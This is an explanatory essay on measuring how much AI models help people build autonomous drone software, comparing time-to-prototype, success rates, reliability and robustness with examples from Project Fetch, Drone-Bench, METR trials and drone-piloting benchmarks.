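# Measuring AI uplift in drone autonomy: time, success rates, reliability and robustness

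## What an uplift study of drone autonomy can count

An uplift study measures how much an AI model improves people's performance at a task. Researchers randomly divide participants into two groups, give one group the model and set both groups the same work. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results. Much of the published work concerns biology, though Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) applied the method to staff programming robot dogs. The same design fits drone autonomy, meaning software that lets a small aircraft carry out a task without a human steering it.

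Random assignment makes the groups comparable. If volunteers picked their own group, the keener programmers might all pick the model, and the difference in results would then reflect their skill. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests of AI models, the group without the model usually keeps basic internet access. The study therefore measures what the model adds to an ordinary web search. This baseline has become hard to maintain because search engines now build AI into their results and participants can use a chatbot at home. Either kind of AI use tends to shrink the observed difference between the groups.

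Organisations use the word "uplift" in conflicting ways, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several of them. RAND, an American research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI safety institute ties uplift to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the term for changes between one version of a model and the next. The plainest and most useful definition of uplift is the difference in results, which can be zero or negative, between people who have an AI model and comparable people who do not.

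Uplift also always depends on the chosen measure. The clearest example is a laboratory study by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to work through tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading models of the time. The preregistered main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people with the models achieved (5.2%), against 5 of 76 without them (6.6%). Yet in one of those tasks, growing cells, the group with the models succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the work into 22 steps, that group also had a higher success rate on 21 of them.

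One could accurately summarise this trial as "no uplift", "six days saved" or "ahead almost everywhere", depending on the measure. The completion measure has the advantage that the researchers fixed it before they saw any data, but almost nobody in either group finished, which left little room for a real difference to show. Hong and colleagues later made a pooled estimate that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

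*Principles and Guidelines* warns against proxies that are easy to score, such as speed, because a model can improve the score without making anyone more capable in the sense that matters. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) ties a study's design to the threat that worries the researchers, so studying organised groups calls for a different experiment from studying one person working alone. The choice of what to count also depends on the threat.

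### Builder and pilot

A self-flying drone's software does several jobs more or less at once. It estimates the aircraft's position and speed from cameras and motion sensors, builds a map of the surroundings, detects the objects or people relevant to the task, plans a path clear of obstacles, and controls the motors to keep the aircraft on that path. The traditional design gives each job to a separate module, which passes its results to the next. Engineers can then see which module went wrong, but a bad map will produce a bad path however good the planner is. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces a shift towards large models that combine these jobs, some of which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into flight commands.

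An AI model can serve as a builder, which writes the drone's software and plays no part after takeoff, or as a pilot, which chooses each movement during the flight. Uplift studies of drone autonomy mainly concern the builder role, since they examine what people can make with a model's help.

Models have become good at building drone autonomy software. In Drone-Bench, the benchmark behind Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, models write code for a drone that finds and follows a person indoors. Bloj's *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to beat an AI-assisted human on all five tasks. The aerospace engineer Holder describes a separate, similarly named benchmark in *drone bench*. It covers working out how an unknown system responds to commands, estimating a drone's position, controlling its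 flight, and training a model to steer from images. Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, solved each task at least some of the time. Neither benchmark has a comparison group of people working without AI, so neither yields an uplift figure.

Models do less well as pilots, and delay is a major reason. Andon Labs, the start-up that made Drone-Bench, said in the discussion under *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding* that models were "really bad" at choosing each action and that the drones moved far too slowly to follow anyone. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with sole control of a drone's movements. The best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, completed 64% of its single-drone runs but typically took 3.5 seconds per decision. When the target was moving and started out of view, it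 completed 47.5% of runs, while GPT-5, which took 1.4 seconds per decision, completed 65%. Gorpynich (2026), in *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions*, thinks most decisions in flight have to be made within milliseconds.

A slow builder can still produce a fast drone, because the speed of the finished code doesn't depend on how long it took to write. Twenty flights with the same code also test one unchanging system, whereas a language model piloting the drone may respond differently to the same scene each time.

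### The four measures

**Time to a working prototype** is the time from the start of work until a version of the team's system first completes the whole task, as judged by a stated test. Later flights don't change the figure.

**Task success rate** is the share of attempts that meet a criterion fixed in advance, or *k/n* for *k* successes in *n* attempts. The attempts may be repeated flights by one system or single tries by many teams, and researchers have to state which. The rate also depends heavily on the criterion. Park and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the model declared that it had arrived while the drone was within a set distance of the target and had it in view. Qwen3.5-9B, a mid-sized model, came within that distance in 63% of its runs but succeeded in only 21%, largely because it failed to make the declaration. If the criterion had required only getting within that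 distance, its success rate would have been about three times as high.

**Reliability** is the probability that a system will succeed again under the same conditions. Researchers can estimate it by flying the unchanged system many times in nominal conditions, the calm and uncluttered setting of a first test. A demonstration, meaning one or a few successes in conditions the builders chose, is very weak evidence of reliability, because even a drone that fails half the time has an even chance of passing a single demonstration.

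*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" more broadly, for a family of properties that includes robustness and the ability to predict failure. Its nearest equivalent to the narrower sense is a consistency score, (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate over repeated runs of one task. The score is 0 when *p* is one half and 1 when the system either always succeeds or always fails. This suits a user who wants to know what to expect, but someone assessing danger needs *p* itself, because the score is the same for a drone that always works and one that never does.

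**Robustness** is how much of its performance a system keeps when conditions get worse or change. Rabanser and colleagues compute it as the success rate under disturbance divided by the success rate in baseline conditions, capped at 1. Their framework leaves out deliberate attacks, but a measure for drones has to include jamming and decoys as well as wind and clutter. Changing the aircraft can matter as much as a change in the weather. In *FLYINGTRUST*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran navigation software in simulation on 36 quadrotor designs in seven settings, 252 combinations in all, and found that success depended on both the aircraft and the surroundings.

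### One system, four scores

In this invented example, a team with help from an AI model builds a drone that must find a marked post and return without touching anything. The drone first completes the whole task on the ninth day, then succeeds in a single demonstration for observers. Next, the team flies 20 sorties (flights that each attempt one task) in calm air over open ground, and 14 succeed. In another 20 sorties, flown in wind and among obstacles, 4 succeed. The software, the aircraft and the rule for success stay the same throughout.

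| Measure | Entry in the invented log | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a working prototype | First success on day 9 | 9 days |
| Task success rate, in the demonstration | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Reliability, in calm repeats | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Robustness, as success in wind and clutter | 4 of 20 | 20% |

The robustness ratio is 20/70, or 0.29, so the drone keeps less than a third of its calm-weather performance in wind. The consistency formula scores the windy flights higher than the calm ones, at 0.36 versus 0.16, because a drone that fails 80% of the time is more predictable than one that succeeds 70% of the time.

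The percentages also rest on very different amounts of evidence, and the perfect score is the least certain because it comes from a single flight. The 95% Wilson interval is 21% to 100% for one success in one flight, 48% to 85% for 14 in 20, and 8% to 42% for 4 in 20.

To measure uplift, a study also needs the same four numbers from comparable teams working without the model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that those teams typically took 18 days and matched the first team on every flight test. The model would then have saved nine days and made no difference on the other three measures. If those teams had still taken 18 days but succeeded on 8 of 20 windy sorties, the model would have sped up its users' work but made their drones perform worse in wind.

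### From a score to a judgement of danger

Harm potential is how likely a capability is to do damage outside a test, how often it could do so, and at what scale. Flight logs don't record it, so analysts have to judge it, using the four measures as part of their evidence.

Rabanser and colleagues score safety with a classical risk analysis formula, multiplying the probability of a harmful event by its expected severity. They leave this score out of their overall average because an agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would otherwise look fine. They are concerned with harm from an agent breaking its constraints. When a drone is in hostile hands, much of the damage comes from the drone working as its operator intends, so better reliability makes matters worse, although a drone can also hurt people by failing, for example if it strays over a crowd. Holder points out that a single drone,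 unlike a biological agent, cannot do nearly limitless harm, so it matters more how many drones someone could fly and how many people could build them.

People disagree about which numbers in the log should inform such a judgement. Holder takes early, patchy success seriously. A model that can do every part of the job some of the time lacks only reliability and coherence over long stretches of work, and Holder thinks coherence improves more dependably than anything else from one model to the next. By that reasoning, nine days and one good flight are already a warning, and the 70% will soon rise. But Holder also doubts that uplift is the main threat, arguing that a sufficiently motivated person could have built such a system in 2022. If so, even saving nine days may add little danger.

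Anthropic and Andon Labs treat low-speed indoor tests as a real signal of where models are heading, but say that assessing operational capability would require more realistic and more varied experiments. A reader who gives most weight to that caution will look first at the 20% success rate. That figure doesn't settle the matter, because its practical significance depends on whether a person has one drone or fifty.

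## The case for timing how long a prototype takes

The main argument for using time to a working prototype as the outcome measure in a study of drone autonomy is that people who lack expertise can often still finish a technical job, but they take longer. They try the wrong approach first, follow bad advice and spend a morning on a fault that a specialist would recognise in minutes. If an AI model supplies some of the missing expertise, it should save them much of that time, and researchers can check this by timing the work.

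Time is also easy to record, since an observer needs only a starting time and a test for when to stop. Timing can show differences that a small study would otherwise miss. If two teams both finish, a pass-or-fail measure scores them the same, even if one took twice as long. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, 68.8% of novices with AI models succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The six-day difference in time on the same task was significant (P = 0.02). No other task had a significant time difference, so this is only modest evidence that time is the more sensitive measure.

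### Project Fetch

The best evidence from robotics comes from Project Fetch. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers and engineers, none experienced in robotics, into two teams of four. Each team had one day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use the AI model Claude. The teams started with the manufacturer's handheld controller. They then had to write their own control program, using the robot's camera and lidar (a sensor that maps the surroundings with laser light). Finally, they had to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself.

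The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously, though the team with Claude came close. Its robot could find the ball, walk to it and move it around.

Much of the difference came from connecting to the robot and its sensors. Incorrect claims online led the team without Claude to discard the easiest method, and it still had no connection by lunch. It got usable lidar data only near the end of the day. The argument for timing predicts this kind of delay. The organisers eventually gave the team a hint, which probably made Claude's advantage look smaller than it was. The choice of participants had the opposite effect, because all eight used Claude every day and half of them had suddenly lost a familiar tool. Anthropic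 expects a smaller gap among people less used to AI.

The team without Claude was faster at two subtasks, writing the control program and tracking the robot's position. The team with Claude took longer on the control program but wrote a better one, which gave the operator live video instead of occasional still images. On position tracking, it had an almost correct solution in about the same time as the other team, but with the coordinates flipped. It switched to a completely different approach, failed, and then went back to fix the original. It also wrote about nine times as much code as the other team, some of it arguably a distraction.

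Even a fast success could be fragile. The team with Claude trained its software to recognise green balls like its own, which worked well in testing. But when someone put the ball on the green artificial grass where the robot had to bring it, the robot at first couldn't pick it out.

In June 2026 Anthropic published results from a second phase, in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, did the programming tasks alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, approved commands and told the model when to start the next task.

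| Tasks | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| The same four and one more | Did not finish | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |

The last column doesn't measure uplift, because no people were doing the work with the model's help. It does show that time can register a change before the success rate does. Opus 4.7 also failed at the autonomous fetch. It could move the robot behind the ball but couldn't control it well when trying to knock the ball back. A study that recorded only whether the robot fetched the ball would have shown failure in both 2025 and 2026, and missed a nineteenfold fall in the time needed for the earlier steps.

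The same result is a reason not to read too much into time, because a huge gain in speed on four tasks didn't carry over to the hardest one. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience than the 2025 volunteers did manage to program that task. The three trials took similar amounts of time, but three are too few to show how often the model would fail. A more basic weakness of the first phase is that it had only one team in each condition, so it can't separate the effect of Claude from differences between the two teams.

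### A drone control station in 100 hours

The largest claimed time saving for drone software comes from *Robot builds a robot's brain* (Burke, 2025). Burke, an engineer at the University of California, Irvine, had AI models write every line of a drone control station, a program that shows the aircraft on a map and lets a pilot send it commands such as "take off" or "return". He puts the human work at about 100 hours. He estimates that Cloudstation, a very similar system that he and his students had written by hand over the previous four years, took about 2,000 hours.

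Both totals are estimates, and Burke gives enough detail to recalculate them. The AI-assisted work took five stretches of roughly 16, 30, 30, 30 and 8 hours, or 114 hours in total. Six undergraduates worked on Cloudstation for two academic quarters, then three graduate students for two quarters, then one graduate student for two more, which makes 20 student-quarters. Burke assumes nine hours a week for ten weeks, or 90 hours per student-quarter, which gives 1,800 hours. His own one or two weeks on the final version add perhaps 40 to 80 hours.

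On these figures the saving is about sixteenfold, a little below the twentyfold saving Burke reports. The estimate also depends on the assumed student hours. Three of the nine weekly hours were contact time with teaching staff, and if students spent none of that time building, the ratio falls to about eleven. Course credit is also a poor measure of time spent, because it reflects the hours a student is supposed to work.

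An elevenfold saving would still be very large, but some of it may not come from AI. Burke began with four years' experience on a nearly identical project, so he knew which features to ask for and could tell when something was wrong. He does say, however, that the AI chose the software's overall structure without guidance. Many of the students, by contrast, were presumably learning as they went. The AI-written version also did less, since it lacked Cloudstation's user logins and its database meant for handling many drones.

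The new station was also not a complete system for autonomous flight. Existing firmware, written by people, kept the aircraft stable and carried out the commands, and Burke left collision avoidance and onboard image processing out of the project. The 100 hours are therefore weak evidence of how long a novice would need to build a drone that navigates by itself.

The project also shows how much a time measurement depends on when the clock stops. The first test flight came after roughly 31 hours, but the drone's position didn't update properly on the map. The first fully successful flight came at around 61 hours. A newer version at about 106 hours had more features, but its takeoff command didn't work properly. The final version, which Burke tested fully in the air, came at 114 hours. Any of these could be called the time to a prototype. By the definition used here, the first completion of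 the whole task, it took about 61 hours, but someone who stopped measuring then would have missed the later problem with the takeoff command.

### When to stop the clock

Before anyone starts work, researchers should set the test a system must pass for them to stop timing, and someone outside the team should judge whether it has passed. Otherwise a team can settle for a less ambitious system and still report a finishing time.

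MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes a project in which Joshua Lynch, an air force cadet who had never written code, spent three months using chatbots to try to build a battlefield aid with functions such as target recognition and communication management. Most of that time went on learning to recognise and work around the chatbots' limitations, and he ended up with a tool for basic document processing. He also didn't realise that the tool was sending documents to an outside AI model instead of reading them on his own computer. Measured against his original goal, the project should be recorded as "not finished after three months" rather than as a prototype completed in three months.

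The study also has to specify whose time it counts. Elapsed time runs from start to finish regardless of team size, while person-hours add up everyone's work. In Project Fetch, members of the team with Claude pursued several approaches in parallel, so a short elapsed time could still involve many person-hours. Burke spent much of his 100 hours waiting for the AI to respond, and estimates that with instant responses he would have needed only a quarter to half as many hours.

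Elapsed time helps in judging danger because it indicates how soon a group could have a working system, while person-hours are a better guide to whether one person could build it alone. A study can record both with little extra effort.

### Teams that never finish

In a difficult study, some teams will still be working when time runs out. Researchers know only that these teams needed longer than the study lasted, which statisticians call censoring. The standard methods for handling it have names like "survival analysis" because medical trials face the same problem when patients are still alive at the end, but in a drone study "survival" means that a team hasn't finished yet.

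Averaging the times of only the teams that finished leaves out the teams that didn't. In this invented example, ten teams work with a model and ten without, and the study ends after 30 days.

| | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing days | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 8, 10, 12, 14, 18, 22, 24, 28 |
| Teams unfinished at day 30 | 6 | 2 |
| Average of finishers only | 13 days | 17 days |
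| Restricted mean time | 23.2 days | 19.6 days |

Twice as many teams finished with the model as without it, but those that finished with it took four days longer on average. The model helped weaker teams finish late instead of never, which raised the average. Averaging only the teams that finished therefore makes the model look harmful.

The restricted mean in the last row avoids this mistake. *Restricted mean survival time* (Royston and Parmar, 2013) describes it as the average survival time up to a chosen point. If *T* is a team's finishing time and *τ* is the cut-off, the restricted mean is the average of min(*T*, *τ*), so an unfinished team in the example counts as 30 days. By this measure, the model saved 3.6 days per team within the 30-day period. An ordinary mean can't be calculated because nobody knows when the unfinished cases would have ended, as *Statistical Issues and Lessons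 Learned From COVID-19 Clinical Trials* explains.

When some teams leave early, researchers need a survival curve, usually estimated by the Kaplan–Meier method. The curve, *S*(*t*), gives the estimated share of teams that haven't finished by time *t*. It starts at 1. Each time a team finishes, researchers multiply the curve's value by the fraction of teams still working that did not finish then. In the group without a model, the first finish lowers the curve from 1 to 9/10, and the second multiplies that by 8/9, giving 0.8. If one team then leaves on day 13 because of illness, seven teams remain on day 14, and the next finish multiplies the curve by 6/7, giving about 0.69. The restricted mean is the area under the curve up to *τ*.

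This works only if teams leave for reasons unrelated to their progress. Teams that quit because they are stuck would probably have finished later than the others, or never, so excluding them makes the group look faster than it was. Hong and colleagues were stricter in their main analysis and counted people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not having completed the work.

Many medical trials report a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which events occur in the two groups and is assumed to stay constant throughout the study. The restricted mean doesn't need this assumption, which seems a poor one for drone building because a model might greatly speed up the first week's programming but do little for later flight testing.

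The restricted mean depends on the cut-off, and it combines two effects, finishing sooner and finishing at all. The six-day difference in the biology trial is a difference in restricted means, so it partly reflects the larger share of the AI group that succeeded. A study should therefore publish the whole curve, so that readers can work out the completion rate at any deadline. In the invented example, four teams in each group had finished by day 16, but by day 30 four teams had finished without the model and eight with it.

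Project Fetch's comparison of 361 minutes with 181 covers only tasks that both teams finished. It leaves out the fifth task in the table, which the team with Claude completed in another 83 minutes and the other team never completed. The true gap between the teams was therefore probably larger than twofold.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Timing matters all the more because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial run at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. Because the tasks were already listed, AI couldn't affect how they were defined.

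The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%. The programmers recorded their own hours on each task, so they seem to have misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI. Burke's comparison depends on a similar judgement, though he had an earlier project to refer to.

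The 19% slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and shouldn't be taken as an estimate of AI's effect now. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

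METR regards these figures as unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and some stayed out of the study. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which are likely to be the ones where it helps most. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. A drone study would have the same problems if its volunteers were used to AI.

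A pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids some of these problems by setting everyone the same job and giving everyone AI. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design compares two models, so it can't show how much either helps compared with having no AI. It could still track whether each new model shortens the time a drone project takes, without asking anyone to give up AI.

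Surveys are cheaper but have the problem that the first trial exposed. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early that year, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. They put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected this gap because people use AI for extra tasks that are now quick but not very important. A fixed goal prevents the gap in a drone study, because a team gets no credit for extras that the task didn't require, such as a polished display.

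### Fast but poor

A team can reach a prototype quickly by building a bad one, and there is good evidence from ordinary software that AI makes this more likely. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI coding tools made programmers more productive, but that only part of the gain reached the firms' finished output. With AI agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, the group with AI models submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as the other group.

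The best reply is to make the stopping test harder. METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass a standard benchmark's automatic tests, so timing that ends when those tests pass often ends too early. Becker and colleagues included the time developers spent on corrections after another programmer had reviewed their work, so repairing hasty code added to its author's recorded time. A drone study could likewise keep timing until a system has completed nine flights out of ten on a course the team hasn't seen before.

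The rules also need to account for repeated attempts. A drone that succeeds on only 20% of its flights has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so a team with a poor system can pass a one-success test by trying repeatedly. Requiring several successes from the same unchanged version makes it much harder for a poor system to pass.

Fewer teams will pass a harder test before the study ends. Researchers can partly address this by recording the time to pass each of several increasingly difficult tests. Burke's times of 31, 61 and 114 hours are an unplanned example. The early times are then useful even if nobody reaches the last test. But if most teams haven't passed the hardest test when the study ends, their times on it can't distinguish them, and researchers have to compare how many passed instead.

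## The case for task success against a fixed standard

The best argument for using task success as the measure is that the pass mark stays fixed. If a 2024 model and a 2026 model attempt the same task under the same rule, their scores are directly comparable. Counting passes also works when teams run out of time, because a team that never finishes has failed.

Results are hard to compare without a shared scoring rule. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *BEDI* that the drone navigation benchmarks CityNav and AerialVLN score flights with different combinations of measures. They propose breaking every drone task into standard subtasks of perception, decision and action, each with its own measure.

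Splitting a task also gives earlier warning. If a mission needs five abilities and a model has four of them, a test of the whole mission shows only a failure, while five separate tests show which single ability is missing.

### Project Pilot and Drone-Bench

Project Pilot is the fullest attempt to test drone autonomy in this way. Anthropic and Andon Labs chose an aerial surveillance task in which a drone has to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Rescue teams could use that capability, and so could someone who wanted to spy on people. For Drone-Bench, Andon Labs split the task into five subtasks, all of which it considers necessary and, together, probably sufficient.

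| Subtask | What the model's code has to do |
|---|---|
| Reconstruct | Turn videos of the office into a 3D model and a flat map of obstacles |
| Localize | Work out where the drone is on the map from its camera view |
| Navigate | Plan a route between rooms and fly it, correcting for errors on the way |
| Detect | Find the right person in the drone's video |
| Follow | Keep that person in view and at a steady distance as they move |

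Andon Labs reproduced each subtask in software, so it could run the models many times without setting up a real drone, whereas Project Fetch was entirely physical. Anthropic had no access to the benchmark, and Andon Labs ran all the tests.

A model passes a subtask if it does at least as well as the solution from Andon Labs' staff, who know AI well but aren't full-time roboticists. The staff wrote their solutions with coding agents, and the combined solutions completed the whole mission. This baseline is higher than what people could do unaided and lower than what a determined team of experts could achieve with AI. Anthropic and Andon Labs chose it to represent a reasonable effort with current tools. They expect that people will feel more pressure to cut back human oversight once models working alone can reliably match it.

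Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers, from GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models got further on every subtask. Fable 5 did best, passing four of the five but reaching only about 47% of the baseline on Reconstruct.

The researchers then tried Fable 5's code on a real drone. It detected and followed the person noticeably better than the baseline did, but the drone couldn't get from room to room by itself. Errors in the model's map carried over into localisation and navigation, and the drone flew into a wall that the software mistook for a doorway.

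A test of the whole mission would have recorded that flight only as a failure, without showing how close the models were to success. Anthropic and Andon Labs concluded from the separate scores that reconstruction was the only missing capability, and that success on the whole task would "suddenly be within reach" once a model could do it. GPT-6 Astra soon closed the gap by passing all five, which Bloj reported in September 2026.

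Models have also improved at a similar skill on a separate test. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* gives a model about 20 photographs of each of 50 apartments and has it draw the floor plans. Random answers score 0 and perfect ones score 1. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 0.586, the same as humans. This makes it less likely that Astra passed Reconstruct only because of something peculiar to that one office.

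Fable 5 passed four subtasks when judged by its best run out of ten, but its average run met the baseline on only three. Average runs trailed best runs by about six months, so Fable 5's average performance in mid-2026 roughly matched earlier models' best runs at the start of the year.

Taking the best of ten runs makes a weak performer look better, but the best run is still relevant to what a builder could achieve. Someone developing drone software can throw away nine bad programs and keep the good one, if they can tell which one it is. The average run is a better guide to what a person would get from a single attempt.

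The setting was also easy in several ways. The drones flew slowly through a single floor plan with a limited number of people, and Andon Labs didn't test outdoors or in large crowds. A pass on Drone-Bench therefore only shows success in that office.

A baseline that people set with AI tools will also become outdated as the tools improve. If Andon Labs sets it again with newer coding agents, the pass mark will rise and old scores will no longer be comparable with new ones. Keeping the old mark avoids this, but it will stop representing a reasonable effort with current tools. Andon Labs could keep the old baseline and add a new one beside it.

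### Holder's four control tasks

Holder's DroneBench, from early 2026, uses engineering tolerances as pass marks rather than a human team's performance, so the marks don't depend on who set the baseline or which tools they had. Each of the four tasks has several requirements, some of which are listed below.

| Task | Some of the requirements |
|---|---|
| Control an unknown system | Overshoot the target value by less than 25% and settle within 2.5 seconds |
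| Estimate a drone's position and speed | Typical errors below 1 metre and 0.5 metres per second |
| Fly a simulated drone to a target | Finish within 10 centimetres, even if the drone's mass is 10% off |
| Train a model to steer from images | At least 75% of headings broadly right for partial credit, 95% for full credit |

The models could run code and make between 15 and 30 attempts, within time limits of seven and a half minutes to three hours. They had a general description of the requirements but couldn't see the scoring program. Holder also kept the benchmark private, partly to protect future results. With any fixed standard, developers who can see the test can tune their models to it, and the score may then rise without much change in ability.

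Claude's overall score rose from about 20% to 60% in three months. Holder had solved every task by hand, most of them in an hour or two, and calculated from METR's findings on how task length affects success that the pass rate should be nearer 80%. The models therefore seemed weaker at drone control than at ordinary software, a comparison that requires a fixed pass mark.

The rise from 20% to 60% is less reliable than it looks. Holder ran the image-steering task only once per model because it was expensive, and Claude Opus 4.6 earned full credit on its single run. If the four tasks count equally, one unlucky run on that task would have lowered the overall score by up to 25 points. None of the tests used a physical drone, and the image-steering task was easier than a real one because the images contained clear arrows and Holder supplied a function for producing training examples.

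Holder asks how long the last 40% will take. An average of four tasks doesn't support a straight-line estimate of three months, because a model could score 60% by doing fairly well on all four or by mastering two and barely managing the others. The remaining work would be very different in the two cases.

### Multiplying the parts

A mission can often fail even when each of its steps usually succeeds. If every step must work and the steps are independent, the mission's success rate is the product of the steps' success rates. For example, a mission with five steps that each succeed 90% of the time has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of success.

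| Success rate of each of five steps | Success rate of the whole mission |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

By the same arithmetic, steady progress on each step can look like a sudden leap to anyone who measures only the whole mission. Raising each step's success rate from 50% to 70% raises the mission's success rate by only 14 percentage points, but raising each step's from 80% to 99% raises the mission's by 62. For the mission to succeed 90% of the time, each step has to succeed about 98% of the time.

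Real steps are rarely independent. If five steps each succeed 90% of the time, the whole mission could succeed anywhere from 50% of the time, if every failure falls on a different flight, to 90%, if all five steps fail on the same flights, perhaps because the light is poor. Only a test of the complete mission can establish the actual rate.

Project Pilot's crash shows how later steps can depend on earlier ones. Fable 5 had passed Localize and Navigate as separate subtasks, but both went wrong on the real drone because they relied on the model's own bad map. Predicting a flight therefore requires knowing how well each step works with the previous step's output. Drone-Bench's scores also shouldn't be put into the formula. The 47% on Reconstruct is a share of the human baseline's performance, not the share of flights on which the map works.

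A set of parts can also leave out an ability the whole task needs. Some evidence of this comes from MissionBench, a simulated benchmark that tests AI as the pilot, presented in *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues, 2026). To find out whether a model's visual perception explained how well it flew, the researchers showed each model the opening images of ten missions and had it mark the target in each and estimate the distance to it.

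Accuracy in marking the target correlated only 0.46 with progress on full missions, and distance error correlated −0.32. Claude Opus 4.6 made the smallest distance errors of any model but completed 3.3% of its missions. Navaratnarajah and colleagues conclude that a mission also requires planning and successive decisions, which can't be tested with a single image. Drone-Bench's subtasks should predict performance on the whole task better than these image tests, since they include navigating and following as well as seeing.

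### How the criterion moves the score

A fixed standard depends on its definition of success, and small changes to that definition can change scores substantially. DroneCATS, the piloting benchmark by Park and colleagues, gives credit only if the model declares that it has arrived. In the first version, Park and colleagues reported that Qwen3.5-9B flew the drone into the target zone in 90% of the episodes where the target was visible from the start, but got credit in only 35%.

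The choice of criterion can reverse the ranking of two models. In the revised results, Qwen3.5-9B reached the target zone in 63% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 51%, but Claude Opus 5 led on credited successes, 46% to 21%.

Park and colleagues defend the stricter rule because, they argue, a drone may pass through the zone without the model detecting that it has arrived. That is a good reason if the model has to work unsupervised. If a person is watching the video, they can see that the drone has arrived, so the share of runs that reach the zone is a better measure of what the person and the model could do together.

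Park and colleagues also trained a small model, Cosmos3-Edge-2B, on examples of drone actions. Its credited success rate rose from 0% to 31%, but it reached the target zone only slightly more often, in 32.5% of runs instead of 26%. Most of the gain came from learning to stop and declare its arrival, so the success rate alone could lead a reader to overestimate how much its flying improved.

The DroneCATS rule is lenient in other respects. A model can make any number of false declarations and still succeed if a later one is correct. In the hardest task for four drones, a commanding model had to read three signs, add up their numbers and send a drone to the place marked with the total. The two best models had the right total in all 16 of their successes, but the rule also counted flights in which other models got a drone to the right place by chance, without working out the sum, which happened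 often.

Even a success rule that keeps its wording can become stricter or looser. The target zone had a radius of 5 metres in outdoor simulations, 2.5 metres in indoor simulations and 1.5 metres in real flights. The small retrained model succeeded in 11 of 20 real flights and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 9 of 20, whereas in simulation Gemini had led by 64% to 31%. Park and colleagues think the small model's quick decisions helped it because radio links add a delay to every step. A difference of two flights is too small to show which model was better, and the real and simulated results are hard to compare because both the setting and the radius changed.

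MissionBench is the clearest example because it scores the same flights in two ways. Its 120 missions include reading a number plate, inspecting a fire, dropping a package and patrolling a road. The published scores come from 30 of them, which 22 models attempted three times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest success rate, 34.8%. In missions that call for a written answer, a second AI model decides whether the answer means the same as the correct one. When Navaratnarajah and colleagues accepted only answers that matched word for word, Gemini's success rate fell to 19.1%.

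The drop came from correct answers with different wording, such as "solar powered" for "solar-powered". In a check of 150 answers, the AI judge marked as correct 94% of those that people considered correct, while exact matching did so for 44%. Neither method accepted a wrong answer, so the more lenient AI judge was more accurate.

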